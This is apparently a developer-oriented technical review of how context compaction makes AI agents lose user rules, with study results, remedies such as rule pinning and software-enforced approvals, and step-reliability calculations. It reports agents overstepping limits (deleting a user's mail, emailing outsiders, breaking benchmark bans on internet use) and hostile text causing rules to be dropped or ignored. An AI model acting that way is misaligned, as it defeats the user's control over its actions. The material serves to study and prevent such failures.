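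Rules about process, such as always searching the web before answering, survived least often. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where instructions about how to work and what not to do were dropped during compaction six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Hostile text in the material an agent reads can also make a summary omit a rule.

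Compacting earlier would give the summariser less material each time, but the rule would have to survive more compactions. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping the rule, the chance of it surviving all seven compactions in the earlier inbox example would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Once a summary leaves the rule out, later summaries cannot restore it unless someone states it again or the agent finds it in a file.

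### What agents do once a rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents then do what the rule forbade. A typical scenario in the paper's benchmark, ConstraintRot, starts with the rule that the agent must never email anyone outside the company. The agent works through a series of harmless tasks, and the harness compacts the history. The agent then receives a request to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, in this case an address outside the company, so the main result does not depend on another model's judgement.

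The study tested seven models on nine rules, with seven versions of each scenario and three repeats, for a total of 1,323 episodes. With the full history in the prompt, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke it in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, and GLM-5.1 in none. These figures for single models are rough because each comes from 27 episodes. When the models were never given the rule, they took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, so compaction moved them more than halfway towards how they behaved without the rule.

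For five of the models, Chen also checked whether the rule was still in the compacted history. The models never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 where it had disappeared. Some of these episodes contained hostile text, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' inbox test, in which most deletions also followed the loss of the instruction.

In a separate check, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule with the full history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not explain the violations.

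#### Organisation-specific rules

Compaction mainly affected rules specific to an organisation. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for general safety norms. The largest increase, 67 points, was for a rule that all emails must be in English. Violations did not increase for rules against disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs.

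This is probably because the models learned in training to refuse the more obviously dangerous requests. They can learn only from the prompt that a particular company bans purchases above $100 or wants its status reports sent through another channel. The same is true of "do not delete anything until I confirm", since deleting old mail is a normal thing for an assistant to do.

This affects how a developer should test an agent after compaction. Asking it to destroy a production database mostly tests its training. It is better to request something that would be fine at another company but that one of the agent's own rules forbids.

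#### The model that writes the summary

In the main experiment, the same model wrote the summary and then acted on it, so the results cannot show which it did badly. Chen separated the two jobs by giving each of three models summaries written by all three. The table shows how often the acting model broke one of five organisation-specific rules.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
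|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The violation rate depended mostly on which model wrote the summary. With GLM-5.1's summaries, all three models did fairly well. With DeepSeek's, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of episodes, so its good record in the main experiment was due to its summaries rather than to greater caution. The acting model still made some difference, since Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. With only 15 episodes for each pairing of models, the smaller differences mean little.

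A developer may therefore choose a strong model for the agent and still get poor results because of the summaries. If the harness uses a cheaper model or a ready-made component to summarise the history, the developer needs to test it together with the agent's model. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 14 of 20 runs when LangMem, a widely available memory library, summarised its history.

### When a missing rule matters

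A lost rule does not always lead to a wrong action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, ran 90 tests on five models. Rules were often missing or damaged by the time the model had to act, but no model proposed an unsafe action.

The results probably differ from those of the other studies because of the final request. In these 90 tests, it was neutral, such as "resolve the ticket", and did not call for the forbidden action. In ConstraintRot, the final request asks for exactly what the rule prohibits. The inbox test is somewhere in between, because deletion is the obvious next step for an agent that has just listed hundreds of emails to delete. Losing a rule is therefore most dangerous when the natural way to finish the task would break the rule and nothing else prevents it.

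The percentages from these studies are not reliable estimates of how often agents fail in actual use, because the ConstraintRot scenarios are short and artificial and the summaries had to fit a tight word limit. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows a summary of several thousand tokens may do much better.

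ConPACT relies mostly on small or open models and on multiple-choice questions. To check whether the format mattered, it also tested six of the rules by letting gpt-oss-120b write its own replies and tool calls. The model obeyed the rule 31.8% of the time after compaction and 99.7% of the time when the rule came after the summary, so the question format alone does not explain the problem. None of the three studies included the most expensive current models, so a developer using one would have to find out how well its summaries preserve rules.

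### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to put the rule in the system prompt, which most harnesses leave untouched during compaction. Chen tested the same rules in different places with three models. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 points when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 points when it was in a tool result.

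Santos-Grueiro found much the same when replaying real histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, in less and less space. Rules in protected positions always reached the model, but the same rules in the ordinary history disappeared or became weaker, depending on how the framework shortened it.

A rule in the system prompt adds only its own tokens to each model call, but the operator has to know the rule beforehand. An instruction that a user types halfway through a job, or one like Yue's, is part of the ordinary history unless the harness moves it. The model may also overlook a rule in a long prompt. In the ConPACT tests without compaction, gpt-oss-120b followed a rule at the start of a 100,000-token tool-use history only 65% of the time, compared with 46% when it was not given the rule. The rule in those tests was in a user message rather than the system prompt.

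#### Pinning

Pinning is an alternative for rules that arrive during the session. The harness stores the rule's exact words separately and reinserts them after every compaction. In the main ConstraintRot experiment, this brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning did not make the agents too cautious, either. Chen gave three of the models similar tasks that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. They completed 99% of these tasks when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the full history.

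The harness can only pin a rule that someone has put into words, so it misses habits and expectations that the user never stated. Hostile text can also still get the model to disregard a pinned rule. In the worst of Chen's tests, this happened in 17% of runs, and labelling the rule as coming from the operator reduced it only to 10%.

The third problem is that pinned rules use up part of the window, and a long list may not fit. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases in which the space for rules was deliberately tight. In 25 of them, a harness that pinned what it could continued without the complete set and gave no warning. A check before each model call stopped the agent in those 25 cases. That is safer, but the work stops too, so the developer needs to decide whom to notify and what happens next.

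#### Extracting rules automatically

Pinning works only if something recognises which sentences are rules. One option is to tell the compactor to preserve every lasting constraint. Wang and colleagues tried this on the chat histories, and it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The instruction adds almost no overhead, but most of the rules were still lost.

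The researchers had much better results with a separate extractor. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the message contains a rule that should apply to later turns. If so, it adds the rule to a list, which the harness places after the summary at every compaction. The list contained 90.3% of the rules in the chat histories, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. The acting model's compliance on the multiple-choice questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds on their own hardware.

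The extractor still misses some rules, and it did worst on those that limit what the agent may do. It caught 88.2% of these on average and 82.7% in chats, so in a chat it would have missed roughly one in six of the rules most like Yue's. Its prompt also includes an instruction to ignore uncertain cases, which keeps one-off requests off the list but may exclude a rule that the user phrased casually.

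The extractor takes rules only from user messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opens with a tool. The developer also has to decide how to remove a rule from the list. If a user writes "don't delete anything until I confirm" and later confirms, an agent that still sees the original sentence may refuse to continue, or may take the approval to cover more than the user meant.

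Showing the list to the user would help with both problems. The user could check that the agent has recorded a rule such as "ask before deleting", add it if it is missing, and correct it if it is out of date.

### Approval enforced by software

All of these remedies give the model text that it may still act against. In the inbox test, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just repeated the instruction. A harness that ran the deletion tool only with a recorded approval would have blocked the deletions in those 13 sessions and in the 30 sessions without the reminder.

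OpenClaw has such a mechanism for commands that the agent runs on a computer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs only if the general policy and a list of allowed commands both permit it and, where the settings require it, the user approves. The program on the machine that executes the command checks these conditions. If the settings require approval and the app that would ask the user isn't available, OpenClaw refuses the command by default.

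The settings can undo the protection. One of them, "full", skips the approvals altogether. The list of allowed commands can also be too broad. Yue's agent handled her mail through a command-line program, and such a program may be able to delete messages as well as search them. If the list allows every use of the program, the agent may delete messages without asking the user.

The same principle applies to stopping an agent, since a message in the chat works only if the model reads and follows it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw, which would mean the software acts on it without relying on the model. None of the messages in her screenshot was just "stop". Before giving an agent access to anything important, a user should know which command stops it and have tested that command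 from the device they will have with them.

Software can only enforce rules that it can check. Before a tool call runs, a program can test the action, object and condition in a rule such as "Delete release files only after verification succeeds", as Santos-Grueiro describes. It can't test "Be tactful with clients" this way, so rules like that have to stay in the prompt. Like the sandbox in Codex, the check applies only to the tools it covers, so an agent that can run any command may be able to delete the same files another way.

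Approval also takes up the user's time, and a user who gets 3,000 separate requests to delete an email is likely to start approving them unread. Asking once for a batch is more practical. The request should list the exact messages or files, and the harness should then allow the agent to delete only those. In the shared-folder example, an approval tied to a list of file names would have saved the annual report, but one for "the drafts from 2024" would not have.

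## How to carry a task across several context windows

When a job outgrows one context window, the agent needs a record of the user's rules, what it has finished, what it has decided and what comes next. A developer can influence what carries over by choosing when the harness compacts the history, which model writes the summary, which old results the harness clears and what the agent saves to disk. The developer can also divide the work among subagents, which have their own context windows and return only a result.

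### When to compact

Most harnesses compact the history when the window is 90% to 95% full, but developers can often set a lower threshold. In October 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested whether the threshold affects the quality of the work. The researchers ran every test in one harness, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, to keep differences between harnesses from affecting the results. They used three benchmarks with time limits of six to ten hours. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine learning paper by writing the code from scratch. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a given test.

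Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest, so frequent summarising did not measurably lower its scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 out of 1 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but only 0.38 at 160,000. At that lowest threshold, it averaged 28 compactions per run across the benchmarks. Its ProgramBench scores hardly changed, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show an effect for any model.

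The researchers offer two explanations for the difference. Newer models may write better summaries and resume the task more easily, or models with million-token windows may have had more training in continuing from a summary. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Codex also did worse in runs with more than about eight compactions, but this is weaker evidence, because an agent that is stuck uses more tokens and therefore compacts more often. The Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time repeating the same tests and rereading files.

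The small sample included three of PaperBench's 20 papers, two programs and six combinations of model and test in PostTrainBench, with two runs per task and setting. Each PaperBench score therefore rests on about six runs, which could easily hide a moderate effect. The thresholds also covered only 16% to 38% of the larger windows, so the results don't show what happens when compaction starts only at 900,000 tokens. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was also tested but rarely filled enough of its window to trigger compaction.

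If a model copes well with compaction, these results suggest setting the threshold at or below the usable context measured for the task. Anthropic's API has a fairly low default threshold of 150,000 tokens, according to the company's tutorial *Context engineering* (He, 2026), which uses a model with a window of a million tokens.

The timing of compaction within a task can matter too. In an example from He, a research agent reads eight long reviews in two batches and takes notes after each batch. In one run, compaction came after the agent had read the second batch but before it had written its notes. A summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything, including four documents of 41,000 tokens each, and the agent finished the comparison without opening them again. He then checked the summary for six figures and found the three central ones but not the three from tables in the appendices.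 The check was crude, since it only looked for each figure or name anywhere in the summary, but it shows the kind of detail an agent should write down before the harness compacts.

### Who writes the summary

In the simplest form of compaction, the agent's own model writes the summary and continues from it. The OpenCode study compared this with four alternatives at a threshold of 160,000 tokens. The table shows the PaperBench scores of the two models affected by the choice of method. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with all five.

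| Compaction method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes the summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, but the harness also clears older tool results as it goes | about the same | about the same |
| Same, but the harness also saves the full history to a file | about the same | about 0.24 |
| Same, but the harness first removes the model's earlier reasoning | 0.43 | about the same |
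| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method did better than the plain summary, and on ProgramBench the choice of method made no significant difference. But some methods lowered certain models' PaperBench scores by up to 20 points, and a developer who tested them only with Claude Opus 4.6 would have missed this.

The Haiku result is the most relevant to saving money, because a small model can read a long history much more cheaply than a large one. Using Haiku worked for Opus but failed for both OpenAI models. The researchers suggest this might be because Haiku and Opus come from the same developer, but they tested only one small model. They also cite an experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, in which summaries by GPT-5-nano worked about as well as those by GPT-5. As with the rule violations in Chen's tests, the result depends on which model writes the summary,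 so a developer has to test the particular pair of models.

Coding agents differ in how they summarise their context. lin-guanguo's *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of personal notes comparing several agents, lists nine sections in Claude Code's summary, including one for all the user's messages, and five in OpenCode's. Of the agents compared, only Google's Gemini CLI makes a second model call to check the summary. According to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Context Engineering*, Anthropic recommends starting with a prompt that captures everything relevant and then cutting what turns out to be unnecessary. In Anthropic's API, a custom prompt completely replaces the default one, as He points out. A developer who writes only "keep all the figures" therefore loses the default instructions to include the current state of the task and the next steps.

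The developer also has to check that the harness actually produces summaries. In the *T1* training run where nearly every full summary failed, the agents kept completing tasks and earning rewards, so the system appeared to work. They took more turns, but this was an ambiguous sign because agents also take more turns when they do more useful work. The researchers warn against simply penalising long runs in such a case, since the agents would still lack the history they needed. They recommend checking what an agent remembers after compaction and whether it repeats finished work. A harness can help by logging the length of each summary, any failure to write one, and repeated tool calls.

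### Why good scores can hide lost rules

The first user message in ProgramBench contains three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In the *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* runs, the first summary omitted about one of these rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the compaction prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

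GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 and never lost all three rules. This difference may account for part of the rise over time, because Opus compacted less often than the other two and so contributed fewer of the later summaries.

Even so, the scores of the newer models hardly changed. The researchers argue that this is because benchmarks of this kind suit compaction. The goal stays the same, no user intervenes, and the agent can reread its progress in files. But a ban on using the internet is recorded only in the history, and the tests that produce the score don't check whether the agent obeyed it. When the researchers gave every run that broke a rule a score of zero, the average fell as compactions increased, from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more.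 Longer runs also give the agent more chances to break a rule, so compaction may not have caused the whole decline.

A more direct test was inconclusive. The researchers examined agents' behavior between compactions, excluding runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases when the latest summary had omitted it and in 0.3% when the summary still included it. With only 26 violations in total, the difference could be due to chance. Of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction. The study gives good evidence that compaction removes rules, but it doesn't show that their removal made the agents cheat. ConstraintRot did show such an effect, in tests where the user later requested the forbidden action.

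In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of the 269 instructions that users had given, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The real sessions used Claude Code, whose detailed summary format may have helped, and Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models. But the summaries in the real sessions still dropped more than a third of the instructions that put something out of bounds, so there is a considerable risk of losing restrictions on what an agent may do.

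Compaction also works badly for tasks that depend on the whole input. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, an agent using GPT-5 and compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line. In the inbox example, an agent can look for unpaid invoices one batch at a time and keep a list. Finding every pair of emails that contradict each other is much harder, because any detail the summary leaves out might contradict another email.

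### What to clear

When He's research agent ran without any context management, its prompt reached 335,000 tokens. File contents made up 96% of the prompt, and the user's request made up 0.1%. Clearing replaces old tool results, such as these file contents, with a short placeholder rather than a summary. The harness keeps the record of each call, so the context still shows which files the model opened, and the model can open them again.

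Clearing tool results needs no extra model call and leaves the user's messages, including any standing instructions, unchanged. But if the agent opened a policy document with a tool, the rules in it may disappear, because the harness clears that result along with the others.

The developer should work out how many tokens the results protected from clearing can occupy, because a limit on the number of results does little when each one is long. In one case, clearing was set to begin at 30,000 tokens, yet the prompt still reached 173,000. The agent had opened four documents of 41,000 tokens each in a single step, and the harness was set to keep the four most recent results.

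Clearing is safest for results that the agent can easily get again. Rereading a local file is quick, but a slow or rate-limited service may take much longer, and a temporary result may no longer exist. Clearing is also less suited to tasks that need several sources in the prompt together. An agent comparing passages from several contracts, for example, might keep reopening the same files.

Old results may also be out of date. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a coding agent read a file, changed it, and then based a second edit on the copy it had read before the change. The second edit failed because the text it tried to replace was no longer there. Their method keeps one current copy of each file in the prompt, which saves space and also prevents this error.

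### What to keep on disk

Files survive both compaction and the end of a session. In another of He's tests, an agent compared four of the eight documents and saved about 3,000 tokens of notes to a file. A second session then had to compare all eight. With the notes, the agent opened only the four new documents and its prompt peaked at 173,000 tokens, compared with 334,000 when it had no notes and opened all eight. The reduction depended on the quality of the notes, since the second session could use only what the agent had written down in the first.

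For large software projects, Anthropic recommends more structure than a page of notes. Its November 2025 post, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, describes a harness in which an initial agent sets up the project and a coding agent then adds to it in small steps, leaving the code in a clean state at the end of each session. Without such a structure, agents left features incomplete, repeated work or declared the project finished too early, according to ZenML's summary of that work, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*.

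According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site that summarizes a talk on the method, the files that the initial agent creates include a progress file, a script that starts the project, and a list of features, each marked to show whether it passes its tests. The code goes into Git, which records every version. The team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that form.

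The shared-folder agent could use a simpler file, with one line per document giving its path, proposed action and status. After a compaction, the harness would tell the agent to read this file before doing anything else. The user's approvals should be in a separate record that only the harness can change. Otherwise, an agent that misremembers a conversation could mark a document as approved and delete it.

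A harness can also store the complete history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a log of every event outside the context window. The harness can retrieve any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. The service is designed this way because nobody can know in advance which details a later step will need, and details that compaction removes are lost unless a copy exists.

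A saved copy of the history helps only if the agent reads it. In the OpenCode tests, saving the full history to a file brought no improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with the file than without it. This is possibly because an agent won't search the file unless it notices something is missing, and a lost rule leaves no obvious gap. A short progress file that the agent always reads is more dependable for continuing the work. The full log is useful for recovering a particular detail and for finding out later what went wrong.

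These arrangements can become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers had the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, and the resets were no longer needed in the same harness. A developer who moves to a new model should therefore try removing such workarounds as well as adding new ones.

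### When to split the work among subagents

The main agent can assign part of the task to a subagent, which starts with an empty history, does the reading and returns a short report. According to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only 1,000 to 2,000. If 20 subagents each read 50,000 tokens and return 1,500, the main agent receives 30,000 tokens instead of a million.

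Dividing a task among subagents works best when the parts are independent and the results are short. Twenty subagents could each go through one subfolder and list the old drafts. It works less well when one part depends on decisions made in another. Two subagents that separately decide which of two reports is the final version might each propose deleting the copy the other chose to keep. Agentic AI's *Context Engineering* reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, similarly advises that subagents should avoid making decisions because those decisions may conflict.

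A subagent has only the information in its own prompt. If the main agent writes "clean up this subfolder" and leaves out the user's rule about confirmation, the rule is lost just as it would be in a bad summary. The harness should automatically add standing instructions to every assignment, and it can give subagents read-only tools. The main agent then gives the user one list of proposed deletions to approve.

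The report is also a summary, so it may omit a detail that turns out to matter. Anthropic's research system reduces this risk by having subagents write their output to files, which the main agent can consult. Agentic AI says the system improved on a single agent by 90.2%. This is Anthropic's result for its own system on research tasks, which divide easily into separate searches. The figure alone doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same total tokens. The OpenCode researchers left a comparison of subagents and compaction in the same harness for future work.

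Developers can also divide a task by role. InfoQ (2026) describes an Anthropic harness with separate agents for planning, producing and evaluating the work. No agent evaluates its own work, but people still have to define the criteria and check at the start that the evaluator's scores are sensible.

### A larger window or better context management

A developer could avoid much of this by choosing a model with a larger window, but filling that window is expensive. Suppose the inbox agent from earlier makes one model call per email, and each call includes 20,000 tokens of overhead plus 400 for every email so far. A history of 2,000 emails fits in a million-token window, but the calls add up to about 840 million input tokens. With ten batches of 200 emails, each starting with an empty history, the total is about 120 million. At Claude Opus 5.5's listed input price, the single run costs roughly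 $3,360 and the ten batches cost $480, before any discount for cached text.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of several methods on 382 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Context management | Model calls per task | Input tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 1,453,000 | $4.57 | 39.9% |
| Keep only recent turns | 40.3 | 1,207,000 | $3.79 | 38.0% |
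| Summarise older turns | 53.5 | 1,036,000 | $3.51 | 39.5% |
| Keep one current copy of each file | 27.9 | 796,000 | $2.53 | 40.1% |
| Keep one current copy and summarise older turns | 29.6 | 644,000 | $2.11 | 36.7% |

Summarising reduced the cost by 23% but required 29% more model calls. Keeping one copy of each file reduced both the cost and the number of calls, and the agent solved about as many tasks. Combining the two methods cost the least but solved 13 fewer tasks than keeping one copy alone. That difference could be due to chance, but a developer should check before accepting the saving.

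The costs in the table appear to count every input token at full price. Caching would narrow the gap, because an unmanaged history keeps the same beginning in every call. Clearing or compacting changes the prompt, so the provider must reprocess everything after the change. Anthropic's API therefore lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time, so the harness doesn't lose the cache to save a few hundred tokens.

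Shortening the context can make an agent faster or slower. A long prompt delays the model's first token at every step, but summaries take time to write, and an agent that has lost its place may need extra steps to recover. In the *T1* training runs, the agents closest to their time limits were often the ones working through compaction. Zheng and colleagues' agent took up to 40% less time with one current copy of each file.

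A larger window reduces the risk of losing text. He's research task would have exceeded a 200,000-token window partway through, and without context management the API would have rejected the next request. With a million-token window, the agent finished. But text accumulates just as quickly in a larger window, and accuracy may fall long before the window is full. The extra room helps most when the agent needs exact details from many places at once, as in a clause-by-clause comparison of contracts, and when tests at that length show that the model can find and use them.

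## How to judge whether a model can carry out enough steps

Good context management gives the model the text it needs at each step, but the model still has to carry out the steps correctly. On a long task, even a small error rate adds up. A developer can estimate the effect from the number of dependent steps and the model's reliability on each one.

### The basic rule

Let r be the per-step reliability, the probability that the agent carries out one dependent step correctly, and let H be the number of dependent steps. Suppose r is the same at every step, errors occur independently, and a single error ruins the task. Then:

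probability of success = r × r × … × r = r^H

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. The developer can also work backwards from a target success rate. To succeed 90% of the time over 50 steps, the agent needs to get about 99.8% of its steps right (0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.998).

| Per-step reliability | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest task with at least 80% success |
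|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 4 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 22 steps |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 111 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 223 steps |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same rule and points out that single-step tests hide this effect. Two models that score 99% and 99.5% on such a test look almost equal, but the second can handle tasks about twice as long.

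The rule applies only to dependent steps, such as the shared-folder agent's decision about which files are drafts. If an agent files 3,000 emails independently and gets 1% wrong, about 30 are misfiled and the rest are fine.

Confirming high reliability also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an agent gets at least 99.8% of its steps right, a developer would have to see about 1,500 steps without an error, such as 30 perfect runs of 50 steps.

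### Errors that agents repair and errors that lead to more errors

The rule is too pessimistic if the agent repairs some of its errors. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects 80% of these errors before they do harm. Then only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the agent's chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 61% to 90%.

To repair an error, an agent needs a sign that something went wrong and a way to undo it. A coding agent often has both, because a failing test reveals the error and Git still has the earlier version. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have no way to recover it, and the deletion tool may only report success. Models can now complete longer tasks than they used to, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original paper on this trend from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributes the growth mainly to greater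 reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

The rule is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this happens, using a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

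All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step, so a short test would not have shown which model to choose for a long task.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, got worse when it contained errors.

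Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also helped when models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which did not reason first, could add no more than six, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could add over 100. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the basic rule, these models were about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% reliable per step, differences that would hardly show up in a short test.

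Adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work, and the study gave models no credit for correcting a wrong total later. For a more realistic comparison, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern of errors leading to more errors. The estimate is rough because it is often hard to tell which step in these tasks was wrong.

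This is a reason for developers to remove failed attempts from the history. After an error, it may be better to restart from the last correct state than to let the agent continue with its mistakes in the prompt.

### How quickly agents decline

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a September 2026 study by the software engineer Shubhra Mittal, tested the basic rule on nine models in 10,664 runs. Three of the four tasks were keeping account balances, tracking a variable and applying edits to a short piece of text. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed only the next link each time. The table shows how often each model reached the end of the chain.

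| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
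| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models were perfect at two steps, although eight were perfect or nearly so according to the paper's text. At 16 steps, none succeeded more than a third of the time. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-72B only on chains of up to four steps would have seen no failures.

Across all four tasks, the curve r^H fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it fits the strongest models in this table less well. Under this curve, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so Qwen2.5-72B should have fallen from 87% at 8 steps to about 76% at 16, but it fell to 13%. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 4. Every figure in the table is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each, so small differences mean little.

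The decline was faster partly because the agents became less reliable as they went on. In long runs, average per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it.

The study's tasks are artificial, and its models are mostly small and all well behind the current leaders. Its projections for longer tasks also don't follow from its own rule. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a 42% success rate at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. He projects 24% at 100 steps, where the rule gives practically zero. Averaging separate projections for models with very different reliabilities could produce this slow decline, but the paper doesn't describe doing this. The measured results are therefore more useful than the projections.

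### Step count or length

An agent's history gets longer as it takes more steps, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes the decline. Mittal argues that the number of steps causes it. He ran the same tasks in three ways to separate the two. In the ordinary version, the agent received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the second, it received the same instructions over the same number of turns but kept only a short window of recent history and a record of the current state. In the third, it received all the instructions in a single prompt.

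Success fell fastest with the shortened history. With a single prompt, success started lower than in the ordinary version but fell at about the same rate. Mittal concludes that length does not cause the decline and that cutting the history to save money is likely to backfire.

The warning about cutting is sound, but the results don't support the broader conclusion that extra text is harmless. Shortening the history may have removed text that the agent needed, such as its earlier reasoning, which would explain the worse results whether or not extra text does harm. None of the three versions added irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps the same. The tasks also had at most 32 short instructions, so the histories were probably much shorter than a working agent's.

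Du and colleagues added irrelevant text to their prompts. In one version of their experiment, they put 30,000 spaces at the start of the prompt, so the relevant information still came directly before the question. Llama's accuracy fell by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17%. The number of steps can't explain these drops. In their other tests, large commercial models generally lost less accuracy.

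The running-total experiment found both effects. Even with a correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length did some harm. Errors in the history made all the models without reasoning less accurate still. Keeping only the most recent turns helped, the opposite of Mittal's result, probably because the latest total contains everything the model needs for the next step and older turns can only mislead it. Whether shortening the history helps probably depends on whether the removed text is still needed.

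A better experiment would vary the number of steps and the length of the history separately. For example, an agent could do tasks of 10, 50 and 100 dependent steps, each with total histories of 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 tokens. The researchers would pad the histories to these lengths with unrelated material and keep everything the agent needs. The number of steps would be a separate cause of failure if success fell as steps were added at every history length, and length would be one if success also fell as the history grew at every number of steps. Repeating some runs with the agent's errors corrected in the history would show how much of the decline came from those errors.

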